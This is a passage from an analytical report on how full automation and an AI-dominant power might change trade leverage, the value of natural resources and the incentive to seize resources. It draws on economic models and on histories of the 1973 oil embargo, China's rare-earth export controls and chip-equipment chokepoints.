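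The larger limitation of these cases is that every ruler still needed some human labor. Georgia's planters used enslaved people in place of the Cherokee, Israel has recruited Thais and Indians, and Angola's oil platforms run on foreign crews. Replacement workers have interests of their own and can leave, as 44,000 of Israel's did. Robots would have no such interests and would not leave, so these cases probably understate how exposed people would be under full automation. On the other hand, planters and concession companies took land and labor because they had few cheaper ways to get rich. An AI-dominant power might be so wealthy that leaving other people alone would cost it very little, and no ruler in these cases was in that position.

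## Economic models of trade and resources after automation

An AI-dominant power with no use for foreign workers might still want to trade. Economists have rightly argued for two centuries that trade benefits both sides even if one is better at making everything. Some people find this reassuring when they think about powerful AI, but a country can gain a great deal from trade and get almost no leverage from it.

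### Comparative advantage

The British economist David Ricardo set out the argument in 1817. It compares how much of one good each country must give up to make another. Suppose a worker in a large country, using machines, can make 100 machine parts or grow 100 tonnes of wheat a year, while a worker in a small country can make 5 parts or grow 20 tonnes. The large country's workers are twenty times as productive in parts and five times as productive in wheat. But the large country gives up one part for each tonne of wheat it grows, and the small country gives up only a quarter of a part. The small country therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in wheat.

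If the two countries trade at half a part per tonne of wheat, the small country can put all 100 of its workers on wheat, grow 2,000 tonnes, keep 1,000 and trade the rest for 500 parts. Without trade, it would need 50 workers to grow the wheat it keeps, and the other 50 could make only 250 parts. The large country gives 500 parts for wheat that it could have grown itself only by making 1,000 fewer parts. Both countries gain, and they would even if robots did all the large country's work.

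If trade stopped, the large country would lose 500 parts a year out of a possible 100,000, or half a percent. The small country would lose half its parts, worth a quarter of its income at the trading price. The small country has gained a lot from trade, but it could do very little harm to the large country by threatening to stop.

A better price would make the small country richer but remove even that small threat. The large country still grows nearly all its own wheat, at a cost of one part per tonne, so its buyers would bid for the cheaper foreign wheat until its price also reached one part. The small country would then get 1,000 parts for its 1,000 tonnes. The large country would pay exactly what the wheat costs to grow at home, so it would lose nothing by ending the trade. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the general rule that a large enough country makes both goods, and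 its own costs set their relative price.

Restrepo applies this to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any valuable work given enough computing power. People would in effect be trading with a very large country of machines. Restrepo argues that machines would do every kind of work the economy can't grow without, such as producing food and energy, instead of specializing in some of it. If only people did some kinds of this work, their output would stay the same while the machines' output grew, and the shortage of what people made would hold back the whole economy. People might keep some inessential work to themselves, perhaps crafts or hospitality.

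Before automation, people and machines multiply each other's output. In a common textbook version, where labor earns 60 percent of income, losing half the workers cuts output by 34 percent, so a general strike hurts the owners of machines badly. Afterward, in the simplest case that Restrepo considers, output becomes a sum:

Y = A(Q + H)

H is the computing power it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. People earn A × H, the value of the computing they save. If they all stopped working, output would fall by the same amount, so the owners of the computers would lose nothing. Average wages in this economy can be higher than they are today, so workers could be well paid and still have no leverage.

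This long-run result assumes that computing power grows without limit. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models published in a journal in 2026, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would take about eight more years to have enough to run as many AIs as there are people, about eight billion. Robots would still have to do the physical work. Until there are enough chips and robots, people with skills that machines lack can stall production, as miners and railway workers could in the cognitive stage.

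### What a country loses when trade ends

Countries trade thousands of goods, but economists can estimate how much a country would lose by giving up trade from two numbers. One is λ, the share of the country's spending that goes to home-made goods. The other is the trade elasticity ε, which measures how sharply imports fall when importing becomes more expensive. *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2012) showed that many of the models economists use give the same estimate from these two numbers.

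When foreign goods become more expensive, buyers lose in proportion to how much they spend on them. A 10 percent price rise on goods that make up 30 percent of spending costs about 3 percent of real income. Buyers also switch toward home goods, and the trade elasticity tells us how far they switch for a given price rise. An economist who sees how far they have switched can therefore work back to the price rise, and from there to the loss. If trade ends altogether, the share of spending on home goods goes to 100 percent and the calculation reduces to:

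loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Arkolakis and colleagues write ε as a negative number, but the formula is easier to read with a positive one.

| Share of spending on home goods (λ) | Loss if ε = 10 | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 30% |
| 0.93 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

The middle row is the United States in 2000, when imports made up 7 percent of its spending. The studies that Arkolakis and colleagues cite put ε between 5 and 10, so by this calculation the country would have lost about 1 percent of its income if it had closed its borders to all goods. The last column is closer to what might happen in the first months of a cut-off, before firms have time to find substitutes.

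If an AI-dominant power's machines could make most things more cheaply than foreigners could, its people would probably spend a larger share of their money on domestic goods. If that share, λ, were 0.99, ending trade would permanently reduce real income by 0.2%. That value of λ is a guess, though. As people get richer they may want more foreign food, wine and holidays, which would lower λ and raise the loss.

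The formula also assumes that labor is the only input to production, which is a major limitation here. We could relabel the labor as robots without changing the algebra, but the formula would still leave out ore and land, which nobody can manufacture.

### Inputs that are hard to replace

Using a single average elasticity for all imports understates the loss from cutting off trade when a few imports are hard to replace. Suppose a country imports from two equally important industries, one with an elasticity of 9 and the other with an elasticity of 1. The average is 5, and at λ = 0.93 the formula gives a loss of 1.4 percent. But the loss depends on 1/ε, so we should average 1/9 and 1/1 instead. This gives an exponent of about 0.56 rather than 0.2, and the loss rises to 4 percent. Nearly all of that loss comes from the industry with an elasticity of 1.

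*Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa, 2012) made this correction for the 49 largest economies and the rest of the world, using 2007 data on 252 industries. The median gain from trade rose from 16.9 to 55.9 percent. These gains are measured relative to an economy without trade, so they correspond to losses of about 14 and 36 percent for a country that gives up trade. About a tenth of industries accounted for roughly 90 percent of the gains.

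The size of the correction depends on how finely one divides the economy. When Ossa grouped the traded goods into 28 industries instead of 251, the median gain fell to 35.2 percent. The ranking of industries is also odd, with lace, ribbons and trimmings as the hardest imports to replace, just ahead of natural abrasives such as industrial diamonds. Ossa's method infers substitutability from how prices and quantities have moved together, so its results reflect how buyers behaved and are weak evidence of whether a factory would stop without a given import. The general point still holds, and it fits the exception to Hirschman's argument about unequal trade, which is a part that the large country can't make or buy elsewhere.

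Economists and officials use the term "chokepoint" for a material, machine or place for which there are few suppliers or no quick substitute. Automation might reduce the number of chokepoints while making some of the remaining ones more important. A power whose AI systems could work out how to make almost any manufactured good would eventually stop needing foreign machine tools and medicines, but it would still import things that exist only in certain places. It might therefore depend heavily on a few countries, though it would need very little from most.

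For other countries, the hard-to-replace import would probably be AI itself. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a small country whose firms replace local workers with AI agents rented from abroad, which the country must pay for with exports. Suppose residents spend 40 percent of their money on tradable goods and 40 percent on local services such as accounting. With balanced trade, the country's total spending can't exceed the value of its tradable output divided by 0.40. If a fifth of what customers pay for services goes to foreign AI suppliers, the divisor rises to 0.48, and the same tradable output supports about 17 percent less spending. Cheaper services make up for some of this, and consumption can rise even while income falls.

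The outcome depends on how much of the cost saving the foreign supplier keeps. Levy Yeyati uses Brazil's national accounts to estimate the threshold once wages have fallen as low as workers will accept. In local services, further use of foreign agents lowers the value Brazil produces if the supplier keeps more than about 15 percent of the saving, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66 percent, because they can use the agents to sell more abroad. Nobody has measured the share that suppliers actually keep, and the accounts predate generative AI, so the estimates don't show how close Brazil is to either threshold. The model also includes a version of what happened to the Nizam of Hyderabad. As local firms lose the skills to do the work themselves, going back becomes more expensive, and the supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed.

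### Whether an automated economy needs foreign customers

Some people think an automated economy would still need foreign buyers even if it did not need foreign workers. The English writer J. A. Hobson made a similar argument in *Imperialism* (1902), claiming that British investors sought foreign markets because workers at home earned too little to buy what British industry could make. Automation could make this problem much worse because machines do not earn wages.

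Fortune (2026) reported on a widely read essay that described a near future of "Ghost GDP", in which the statistics record growing output but the money from it never reaches most people. Alex Imas explains in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* how output itself could fall. Workers spend most of what they earn, while rich owners of capital may already have everything they want to buy. If automation moves income from workers to owners, firms can't sell what they make, so they cut production and investment.

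*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms may automate too much even if they foresee that layoffs will reduce their sales. In one of its examples, AI does a job for 30 percent of the worker's wage, so automating the job saves the firm 70 percent of the wage. The laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay elsewhere and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales worth 35 percent of the wage. That loss is spread across all the firms in the industry, so when there are many, each bears almost none of it. As a result, they automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group. In this model, foreign customers would raise every firm's sales without changing how much any firm automates, because automating a job would still save the firm the same amount and cost it the same small share of the lost sales.

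A government can fix a shortage of demand without finding buyers abroad. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy with no foreign trade, in which automation can cause a slump for much the same reasons. If the central bank cuts interest rates far enough to keep everyone employed, the slump becomes a boom, because firms invest heavily in the new machines. This may not always work, because prices tend to rise early on, and weak spending by workers may later require interest rates below zero, which central banks find hard to deliver. Fornaro and Wolf also suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor. Hobson too proposed a domestic remedy, higher incomes for British workers, which he thought would remove the economic motive for empire.

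Owners can also use output that nobody wants to consume to build more machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can do all the work, including making other machines. If each machine can build a third of another one per year and owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by a third every year without any outside customers. Growth would stop only if owners saved almost nothing. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that investment equals whatever output people do not consume. A shortage of demand can't occur in its model, so its results are not evidence against the possibility of one.

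*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a stage at which automation still depends on workers' savings, which help pay for the machines that replace them. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can run short of funds. Past a "breakaway" point, the income from machines is enough to finance more machines. Before that point, foreign savers could presumably make up the shortfall, which would give people who lend to AI companies some influence that would end at breakaway.

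An automated economy would not need exports for their own sake, but they would still be useful as payment, because a power that wants copper and doesn't take it by force has to offer something for it. AI companies with large foreign sales would also lobby against losing them, and those sales would help cover the fixed cost of developing AI while rival powers were still racing each other. These interests belong to particular firms during the race, and a government that had already won could overrule them.

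### Whether raw materials gain or lose value

People abroad would most obviously still have raw materials and land to sell. Economists disagree about how automation would affect the value of these resources, mainly because they make different assumptions about what machines replace.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worry that AI will help rich countries use fewer natural resources and so impoverish the countries that export them. In their model, the world makes goods from skilled labor and natural resources, and an innovation lets skilled labor take over some tasks that used to need resources. The world gets richer, which raises demand for everything, but a smaller share of spending goes to resources. If there is half a unit of resources for each unit of skilled labor, and the innovation cuts the resource share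 of income from 10 to 9 percent, world output rises by 0.7 percent and the exporters' income falls by 9.4 percent. Exporters gain only if resources are extremely scarce to begin with.

An oil exporter that buys its food abroad could be in serious trouble. Within one country, a government can tax the winners from automation and compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution does this between countries. They also expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

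The same paper contains a case with the opposite result, in which machines become perfect substitutes for labor and both need natural resources to work with. In the long run, competition from machines holds wages down, savers build machines until the return on them is back to normal, and resource owners receive all the gains from growth. Resource exporters therefore gain in this case, which is close to full automation as defined here, whereas they lose if machines replace resources.

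The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. Above 1, they replace each other easily, and below 1, poorly. Suppose machines do all the work, their number rises tenfold, and the supply of resources stays fixed. Resources start with 5 percent of income and machines with 95 percent, a ratio of about 0.053. Under the standard constant-elasticity formula, with σ for the elasticity, the ratio changes like this:

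new ratio = old ratio × 10^((1 − σ)/σ)

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio rises to 0.53 and the resource share to about 34 percent. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is −0.5, and the share falls to 1.6 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Resource share of income | Income of resource owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 times as high | 34% | 48 times as high |
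| 1 | 8.9 times as high | 5% | 8.9 times as high |
| 2 | 9.3 times as high | 1.6% | 3.1 times as high |

Resource owners get richer in every row, even where their share collapses, because the economy has grown so much. But their bargaining power could end up strong or nearly worthless, depending on the elasticity. Suppose half of all resources lie abroad and the foreign owners stop selling. At an elasticity of 0.5, the rest of the world loses about 10 percent of its income after the tenfold growth, compared with 2.3 percent before it. At an elasticity of 2, the loss after growth is only 0.14 percent.

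Foreign sellers also have much more leverage when they act together. If the sellers who refuse to trade hold a tenth of the world's resources, everyone else loses only 0.25 percent, even at the low elasticity. If they hold half, the loss is forty times larger. A small supplier's refusal does little harm because buyers stop paying when deliveries stop, and the payments saved nearly cancel the output lost.

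Resource-saving technology weakens the exporters' position without necessarily making them poor. If the elasticity is 0.5, machines multiply tenfold, and industry gets five times as much out of each tonne, the resource share is 9.5 percent instead of 34 percent. Resource owners still earn 18 times what they did at the start, and efficiency would have to rise more than a hundredfold to leave them worse off than they began. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, exporters lose from a much smaller innovation because the rest of the economy stays the same size.

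The historical evidence is somewhat against the low elasticity, at least over decades. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not rising appreciably, although the world has accumulated an enormous amount of machinery. Either machines can substitute for resources fairly well in the long run, or people keep finding ways to use less. Trammell and Korinek also think a hard limit on growth is unlikely in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth, and rare earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy could extract them from poor ore. Cheap energy would then limit what any one country could charge for them.

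Output could grow very fast even with a fixed supply of land. Trammell and Korinek work through the middle case, an elasticity of 1, with land earning 5 percent of income. Before automation, when capital earns about a third of income, output grows at about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress. Once machines can do people's work, it grows at 20 times that rate. Technological progress of 1 percent a year would then raise both output and landowners' incomes by 20 percent a year.

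The main shortage may also be of something other than metals. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once AI can do all cognitive work, physical capital such as computers and robots will be the scarce resource. An AI-dominant power would own most of that capital, and foreign ore would matter to it only to the extent that ore limited how fast it could build more. Land could also gain value, because people who can buy manufactured goods for almost nothing have more left to spend on things that nobody can reproduce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models this and includes a feedback in which asset owners spend part of their income on the good in fixed supply, which raises its price further. Owners of a pleasant coastline might gain from this, but renters there would not.

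### Trade or seizure

All of these models assume that buyers pay for what they want. An AI-dominant power could instead take it without paying, and automation would arguably make that option much more attractive.

One argument is that strong countries mostly trade with weak ones today, rather than invade them, because most of the value in a modern economy comes from people's work, which earns around two-thirds of income in rich countries. An invader can't easily seize this value, because people resist, flee or work badly, and the war destroys much of what they would have produced. The United States could defeat Mexico's army, but it would have trouble running Mexico at a profit and would lose one of its biggest trading partners. If machines did all the work, most of the value would lie in land, minerals and equipment, which are much easier to take. The invader could also bring its own robots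 to replace the output of the people it had driven out.

Parts of this argument fit the history quite well. Settlers who wanted land and had little use for its inhabitants' labor behaved much as it predicts. A few modern states already get most of their income from something an invader could take. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 largely for its oil and money, although a coalition led by the United States drove it out within months. Other small oil states have kept their independence partly because stronger countries protect them, but nobody could protect them from a power that can out-fight all others. The claim that people's skills now deter conquest is weaker, since the occupiers Liberman studied extracted a great deal from skilled workers in France.

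Suppose a tonne of copper costs 4,000 dollars to mine in a foreign country, and the AI-dominant power could get the same tonne from poor ore at home for 12,000. If the foreign country charges 10,000, refusing to buy would cost the power 2,000 dollars a tonne, which is all the leverage the exporter has. Seizing the mine would save the power 6,000 a tonne, less the cost of taking and holding it. If the exporter charges 6,000 instead, refusing to buy would cost the power 6,000 a tonne, and seizing the mine would save only 2,000, less the same costs. A lower price therefore gives the exporter more leverage and the power less reason to seize the mine.

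The threat of seizure alone can push the price down. Suppose holding the mine would cost 3,000 dollars a tonne, bringing the total cost of seized copper to 7,000. The power then has no reason to pay anyone more than 7,000, and the exporter would have to accept that price or risk an invasion, even if the market price were 10,000. A shortage that raised the market price to 20,000 wouldn't help the exporter, because it wouldn't change the cost of seizure. The exporter's income then depends on how expensive its territory is to hold, which depends mostly on whether the people there resist. Robot guards would lower that cost. If holding the mine cost only 500 dollars a tonne, the exporter could charge at most 4,500.

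In a fast-growing automated economy, a war to seize foreign resources would use machines that could be building more machines. Trammell and Korinek's models also imply very high interest rates during such growth, which make it less worthwhile to spend resources now to seize a mine that pays off slowly. The power might reasonably prefer to buy copper for a few percent of its income and put its robots to work at home. These reasons against seizure would be weaker if a shortage of land or minerals eventually slowed growth, because the power would give up less by sending idle machines abroad just as those resources became most valuable.

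Citizens' concern for their own property might also discourage an AI-dominant power from seizing foreign resources. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a future in which people keep an economy of their own alongside a much larger automated one, provided the automated economy respects their property. Citizens of the AI-dominant power would have reason to want this too, since most of them would also live off property or transfers instead of wages. They might worry if their government took foreign mines whenever that was profitable, but it could reassure them by protecting property at home and not abroad, as colonial governments often did.

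An exporter that agreed to sell cheaply in return for being left alone would have no way to enforce the bargain. Seizing the exporter's mine would keep getting cheaper for the power as its machines improved, so a price low enough to prevent an invasion one year might be too high a few years later.

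## The record of embargoes, export controls and refused bases

Weaker states have often tried to win concessions from stronger ones by refusing to sell them goods or host their troops. These attempts show how much leverage a government or company can get from oil, metals, machines or territory, and how quickly a rich country finds substitutes once it needs them.

### The Arab oil embargo

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to regain land it had taken in 1967. Arab oil producers, angry that the United States was rearming Israel, stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. Most of them also reduced their total output so that the two countries could not buy the oil elsewhere. They threatened to cut another 5 percent each month. By November they were producing 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a drop equal to about 7.5 percent of world output.

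Oil rose from $2.90 a barrel to $11.65 by January 1974, as Corbett recounts in *Oil Shock of 1973-74*. Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago* finds that the embargo itself did little, because oil companies rerouted tankers and producers such as Iran and Venezuela never joined. The higher price did the damage. US unemployment rose from 4.9 to 8.5 percent between 1973 and 1975, and the British and German economies stagnated for three years.

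The Arab governments wanted other countries to make Israel withdraw and to support the Palestinians. Licklider (1988), in *The Power of Oil*, tracked the policies of five target countries from 1967 to 1982 to see whether they gave way. The Dutch signed a European statement calling on Israel to end its occupation, but they had voted for a similar United Nations resolution the year before, and the embargo on them continued anyway. Japan, which got around 70 percent of its energy from imported oil, received four demands, including that it break off diplomatic and economic ties with Israel. It met none of them, but it issued a vague threat to reconsider its policy toward Israel and promised the region up to $3.3 billion in aid, much of which it seems never to have paid.

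The American case is harder to judge. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated an Israeli pullback from parts of the Sinai in January 1974, and the embargo ended in March while he was working on a second pullback, this one with Syria. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger advised President Nixon to tell reporters that the Arabs had lifted the embargo "without condition", but a line written for reporters is weak evidence of what the two sides understood. Licklider thinks US policy would have been much the same without the embargo, since its aims predated the embargo and Kissinger worried more about the Soviet Union. The Dutch, British and Japanese governments became friendlier to the Arab side over the following decade. Licklider attributes most of that to the producers' new wealth, which made them valuable customers.

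Licklider explains the poor results by the politics of the target countries. An open threat turns a dispute about policy into one about independence, and giving in then hurts a politician more than a fuel shortage does. No major party in any of the five countries attacked the government for failing to cope. His evidence is thinnest for Japan, where the public came close to panic and no opinion polls tracked views of Israel over time.

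Officials in Washington also considered taking the oil by force. According to Business Recorder, British intelligence chiefs told ministers in December 1973 that the United States would rather risk military action than be held to ransom again. Congress later asked its researchers whether a seizure could work, a request that Willner's *The 1975 congressional feasibility study on "Oil fields as military objectives"* traces to fears of another embargo. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975) lists five things the United States would have to do: capture the installations intact, hold them for weeks or years, repair damage quickly, run them without the owners' help, and protect the tankers on the way home.

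The researchers doubted that American forces could do the first four if the owners resorted to sabotage. There were too few paratroopers, and ships were too slow, to secure the wells before trained teams wrecked them. Holding the fields would take two to four divisions for a long time, and the government might have to draft American oil workers to replace the foreign ones. The researchers also thought the Soviet Union might intervene. Robots would make it easier to hold, repair and run the fields, and an AI-dominant power by definition has no rival comparable to the Soviet Union. Sabotage in the first hours would remain a problem, so an oil state's best defense against such a power might be to place explosives around its wells in advance.

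The United States also had little need to invade. Arab producers supplied only about 5 percent of its oil in 1974, and simple measures such as limits on driving could have saved more than that. An embargo by every member of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), including its non-Arab members, would have removed about 20 percent of US oil, or 9 percent of US energy. The researchers thought this would be painful but would never threaten the country's survival. They were much more worried about Japan and Western Europe.

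Substitutes took about a decade to arrive. Kemp, a Reuters energy columnist, puts OPEC's export revenue at $14 billion in 1970, $116 billion in 1974 and $265 billion in 1980. The high price made it profitable to drill in costlier places, and drivers and power companies used less oil. By 1985 revenue had fallen to $72 billion. The producers had earned an enormous amount of money, but they had won almost no change in policy toward Israel and now faced new competitors.

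### Why refining is the usual chokepoint

Rare earths are 17 metals, a few of which go into the strong magnets inside electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. Most are fairly common, but they occur together in the same rock and are so alike chemically that they are hard to separate. After a mine crushes and concentrates the ore, a refinery dissolves it in acid and passes the liquid through a chain of tanks containing a solvent, which absorbs one element slightly more readily than its neighbor in the periodic table.

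If each tank doubles the ratio of one element to its neighbor, splitting an even mixture into two products that are each 99.9 percent pure takes at least 20 tanks. The ratio must change from 999 to 1 at one end of the chain to 1 to 999 at the other, a factor of about a million, which is roughly 20 doublings. If each tank raises the ratio by only half, the chain needs about 34. Real plants need several times the minimum and have to repeat the process for each pair of neighboring elements, so a full refinery may have more than a thousand tanks. Getting them all to run in balance takes experience that few people outside China have.

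According to International Energy Agency figures quoted by Human Progress, a website that tracks long-run trends, China mines about 61 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 92 percent. The difference is mostly ore that other countries mine and send to China. Until April 2025 this included most of the output of Mountain Pass in California, one of the world's richest deposits, so the United States depended on Chinese refining even though it had its own ore.

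China's lead came from low costs, weak environmental rules and decades of state support. The small size of the market then discouraged competitors. Annual sales of rare earths total only a few billion dollars, so one large producer can push the price below what a newcomer needs. Molycorp, the company that reopened Mountain Pass when prices were high, went bankrupt in 2015 after they fell. Gallium, a metal used in fast chips and radar, has a similar history. It occurs in aluminum ore worldwide, but nearly all the plants that extract it are in China.

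Owning ore without a refinery gives little leverage. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel group in northern Myanmar, captured mines that supply a large share of the heavier, scarcer rare earths. Chinese refineries were the only real buyers. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had threatened to stop buying unless the rebels gave up their attack on the town of Bhamo.

### China's cut-off of Japan in 2010

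On September 7, 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had rammed two of its coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. About two weeks later, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* reports that in a Japanese government survey, all 31 companies that confirmed they traded in rare earths had met obstacles. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), an article from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri.

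China denied that it had imposed an embargo. Ifri pointed out at the time that China had cut its export quota for the whole world by 40 percent that year and that exporters had nearly used it up, so shipments to Japan might have stopped anyway. But the quota can't easily explain why every firm surveyed reported trouble in the same week, which makes a deliberate stoppage more likely, whoever ordered it.

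Japan released the captain on September 24, days after the shipments stopped. China had also detained four Japanese employees of a construction company and canceled high-level meetings, so we can't tell how much the cut-off contributed to his release. Japan did not change its claim to the islands. In 2012 it bought three of them from their private owner, and China did not repeat the cut-off, although Japan was still a large buyer of its rare earths.

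The shortage raised prices everywhere. Cerium, used to polish glass, went from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to more than $150 by July 2011, according to Human Progress. Glass makers soon switched to zirconium powders or recycled their cerium, and magnet makers learned to use less of the scarcest metals. By 2012 Japan was buying fewer rare earths in total and a smaller share of them from China, which had supplied 82 percent directly in 2010, according to Japanese customs data cited by Ifri. Japan also lent money to Lynas, an Australian mining company, which opened a refinery in Malaysia in 2013.

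Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (2021), treat the episode as close to the most favorable case for economic sanctions, yet find that these adjustments kept the cost to Japan low. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that China's restrictions pushed foreign users of rare earths to innovate, perhaps by enough that the restrictions ended up helping those industries.

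Yet Japan still bought more than half of its rare earths from China a decade later. Once China relaxed its export limits, prices fell, and customers had less reason to pay extra to buy from other suppliers. A seller can therefore recover much of its leverage by leaving exports unrestricted for a few years.

### China's controls of 2025 and the American response

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require a license for every export of seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. China's magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier. In Europe, the price of dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, roughly tripled within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets.

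The United States spent about $170 million on rare-earth metals and compounds from all countries in 2024, less than it spends on imported goods in half an hour. A purchase that small would normally give the seller little leverage, but American firms could not quickly get the metals or magnets elsewhere, and some of the factories that needed them made cars and missiles.

The American government gave up a good deal but got something in return. In May the two sides cut the tariffs they had just raised, the American rate from 145 to 30 percent and the Chinese rate from 125 to 10. When China was still slow to issue licenses, Washington blocked sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. It lifted those curbs by early July, after China agreed to speed up the licenses.

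The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. On October 9 China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. Both countries suspended their new restrictions for a year, and the United States also cut a tariff by ten percentage points.

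The truce was still in force in late 2026, renewed for short periods. On November 9 China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, described the extension as mutual. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that a separate notice of November 24 allows exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers until January 27 but keeps the ban on sales to the US military. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, with another planned.

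China kept its April 2025 license system, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article. Licenses are more flexible than an embargo because officials can approve some customers and delay others, and they learn from each application who needs what. Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule*, finds that in the six months after the South Korean summit China exported more magnets than in any of the previous four years, but shared them unevenly among its main trading partners. A buyer who gets enough magnets has less reason to pay for a refinery at home.

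This was the most successful of the three attempts to use raw materials as leverage. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz 2026) offers a model that helps to explain why. In it, the concession a rival can get by threatening a trade crisis depends on how visible the shortages would be to voters, how reliably third countries could fill the gap, how much each side depends on the other's trade, and how strongly people object to giving in. In 2025 a closed car plant was very visible and no third country could fill the gap. China was also asking the United States mainly to undo things it had done a few weeks earlier, which is easier to accept than abandoning an ally. But tariffs were hurting American importers, and China had stopped buying American soybeans, so the metals were probably not the only reason China succeeded. The United States also kept its tariffs well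 above their level at the start of 2025.

### What faster mining and processing would change

Replacing Chinese refining is slow at present. MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, announced a magnet factory in Texas in December 2021 and began commercial production there about four years later. The company has the US Defense Department as its largest shareholder and a guaranteed minimum price, and its next plant is due in 2028. Opening a new mine takes longer. The International Energy Agency has estimated an average of more than 16 years from discovery to production, about 12 of them for exploration and studies.

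A rough calculation shows how much automation might shorten this delay. Suppose a refinery takes one year to design and approve, two to build and two to learn to run well. A buyer with a year's stock of the refined metals is then exposed for four years. If AI systems cut the design to two months, robots build the plant in six months and the learning takes one year, the refinery is ready in twenty months and the buyer is exposed for eight. If going without the metals would cost 50 billion dollars a year, the most it could be worth paying to avoid the shortage falls from 200 billion dollars to about 33 billion.

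The result depends most on how long it takes to learn to run the refinery. If that still took two years, the buyer would be exposed for twenty months, at a cost of about 83 billion. A refinery's tanks take weeks or months to settle after each adjustment, and faster thinking can't shorten that wait much, although a good simulation might reduce the number of adjustments. A larger stock might be cheaper than any of this. Rare earths are compact and keep well, and two years' supply for the whole American economy would cost very little compared with the possible losses.

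Refineries can be built almost anywhere with power and chemicals, so the leverage they give would probably disappear early in full automation. Some of it would probably disappear sooner, during cognitive automation, if the missing input is mostly expertise. Leverage would then shift to places with unusual deposits. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around 70 percent of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries and jet engines. In February 2025 it suspended cobalt exports and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled within a year. But battery makers began moving to cobalt-free cells well before the suspension, and higher prices will speed up that shift.

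### Machines for making chips

Advanced chips are much harder to replace than metals. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. Nearly all the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Any one of these could halt production of new AI chips, although existing chips would continue to run.

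These chokepoints have mostly worked for the United States, against China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. The Chinese company Huawei still released a phone with a fairly advanced chip in 2023. The chip's manufacturer had made it by running older Dutch machines over the same layer several times, which is slower and more wasteful. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet machine that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. That would be nine to eleven years after the Dutch refusal, whereas Japan took about two years to make its first adjustments to the rare-earth shortage.

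Kranz lists official targets for self-sufficiency, including China's aim to meet 70 percent of its chip demand from domestic production by 2025. Most estimates for the early 2020s were below 25 percent. The United States has also been slow, though it could buy help from the companies it depended on. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, when its most advanced processes were still only in Taiwan.

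Taiwan and South Korea have gained little bargaining power over the United States from their position. In 2025 South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion there in return for lower tariffs, and in January 2026 Taiwan made a similar deal for $250 billion from its companies. Both countries rely on American protection and customers, which offsets much of their advantage. The Netherlands is similarly constrained because ASML's machines contain an American-made light source, which lets Washington restrict their sale.

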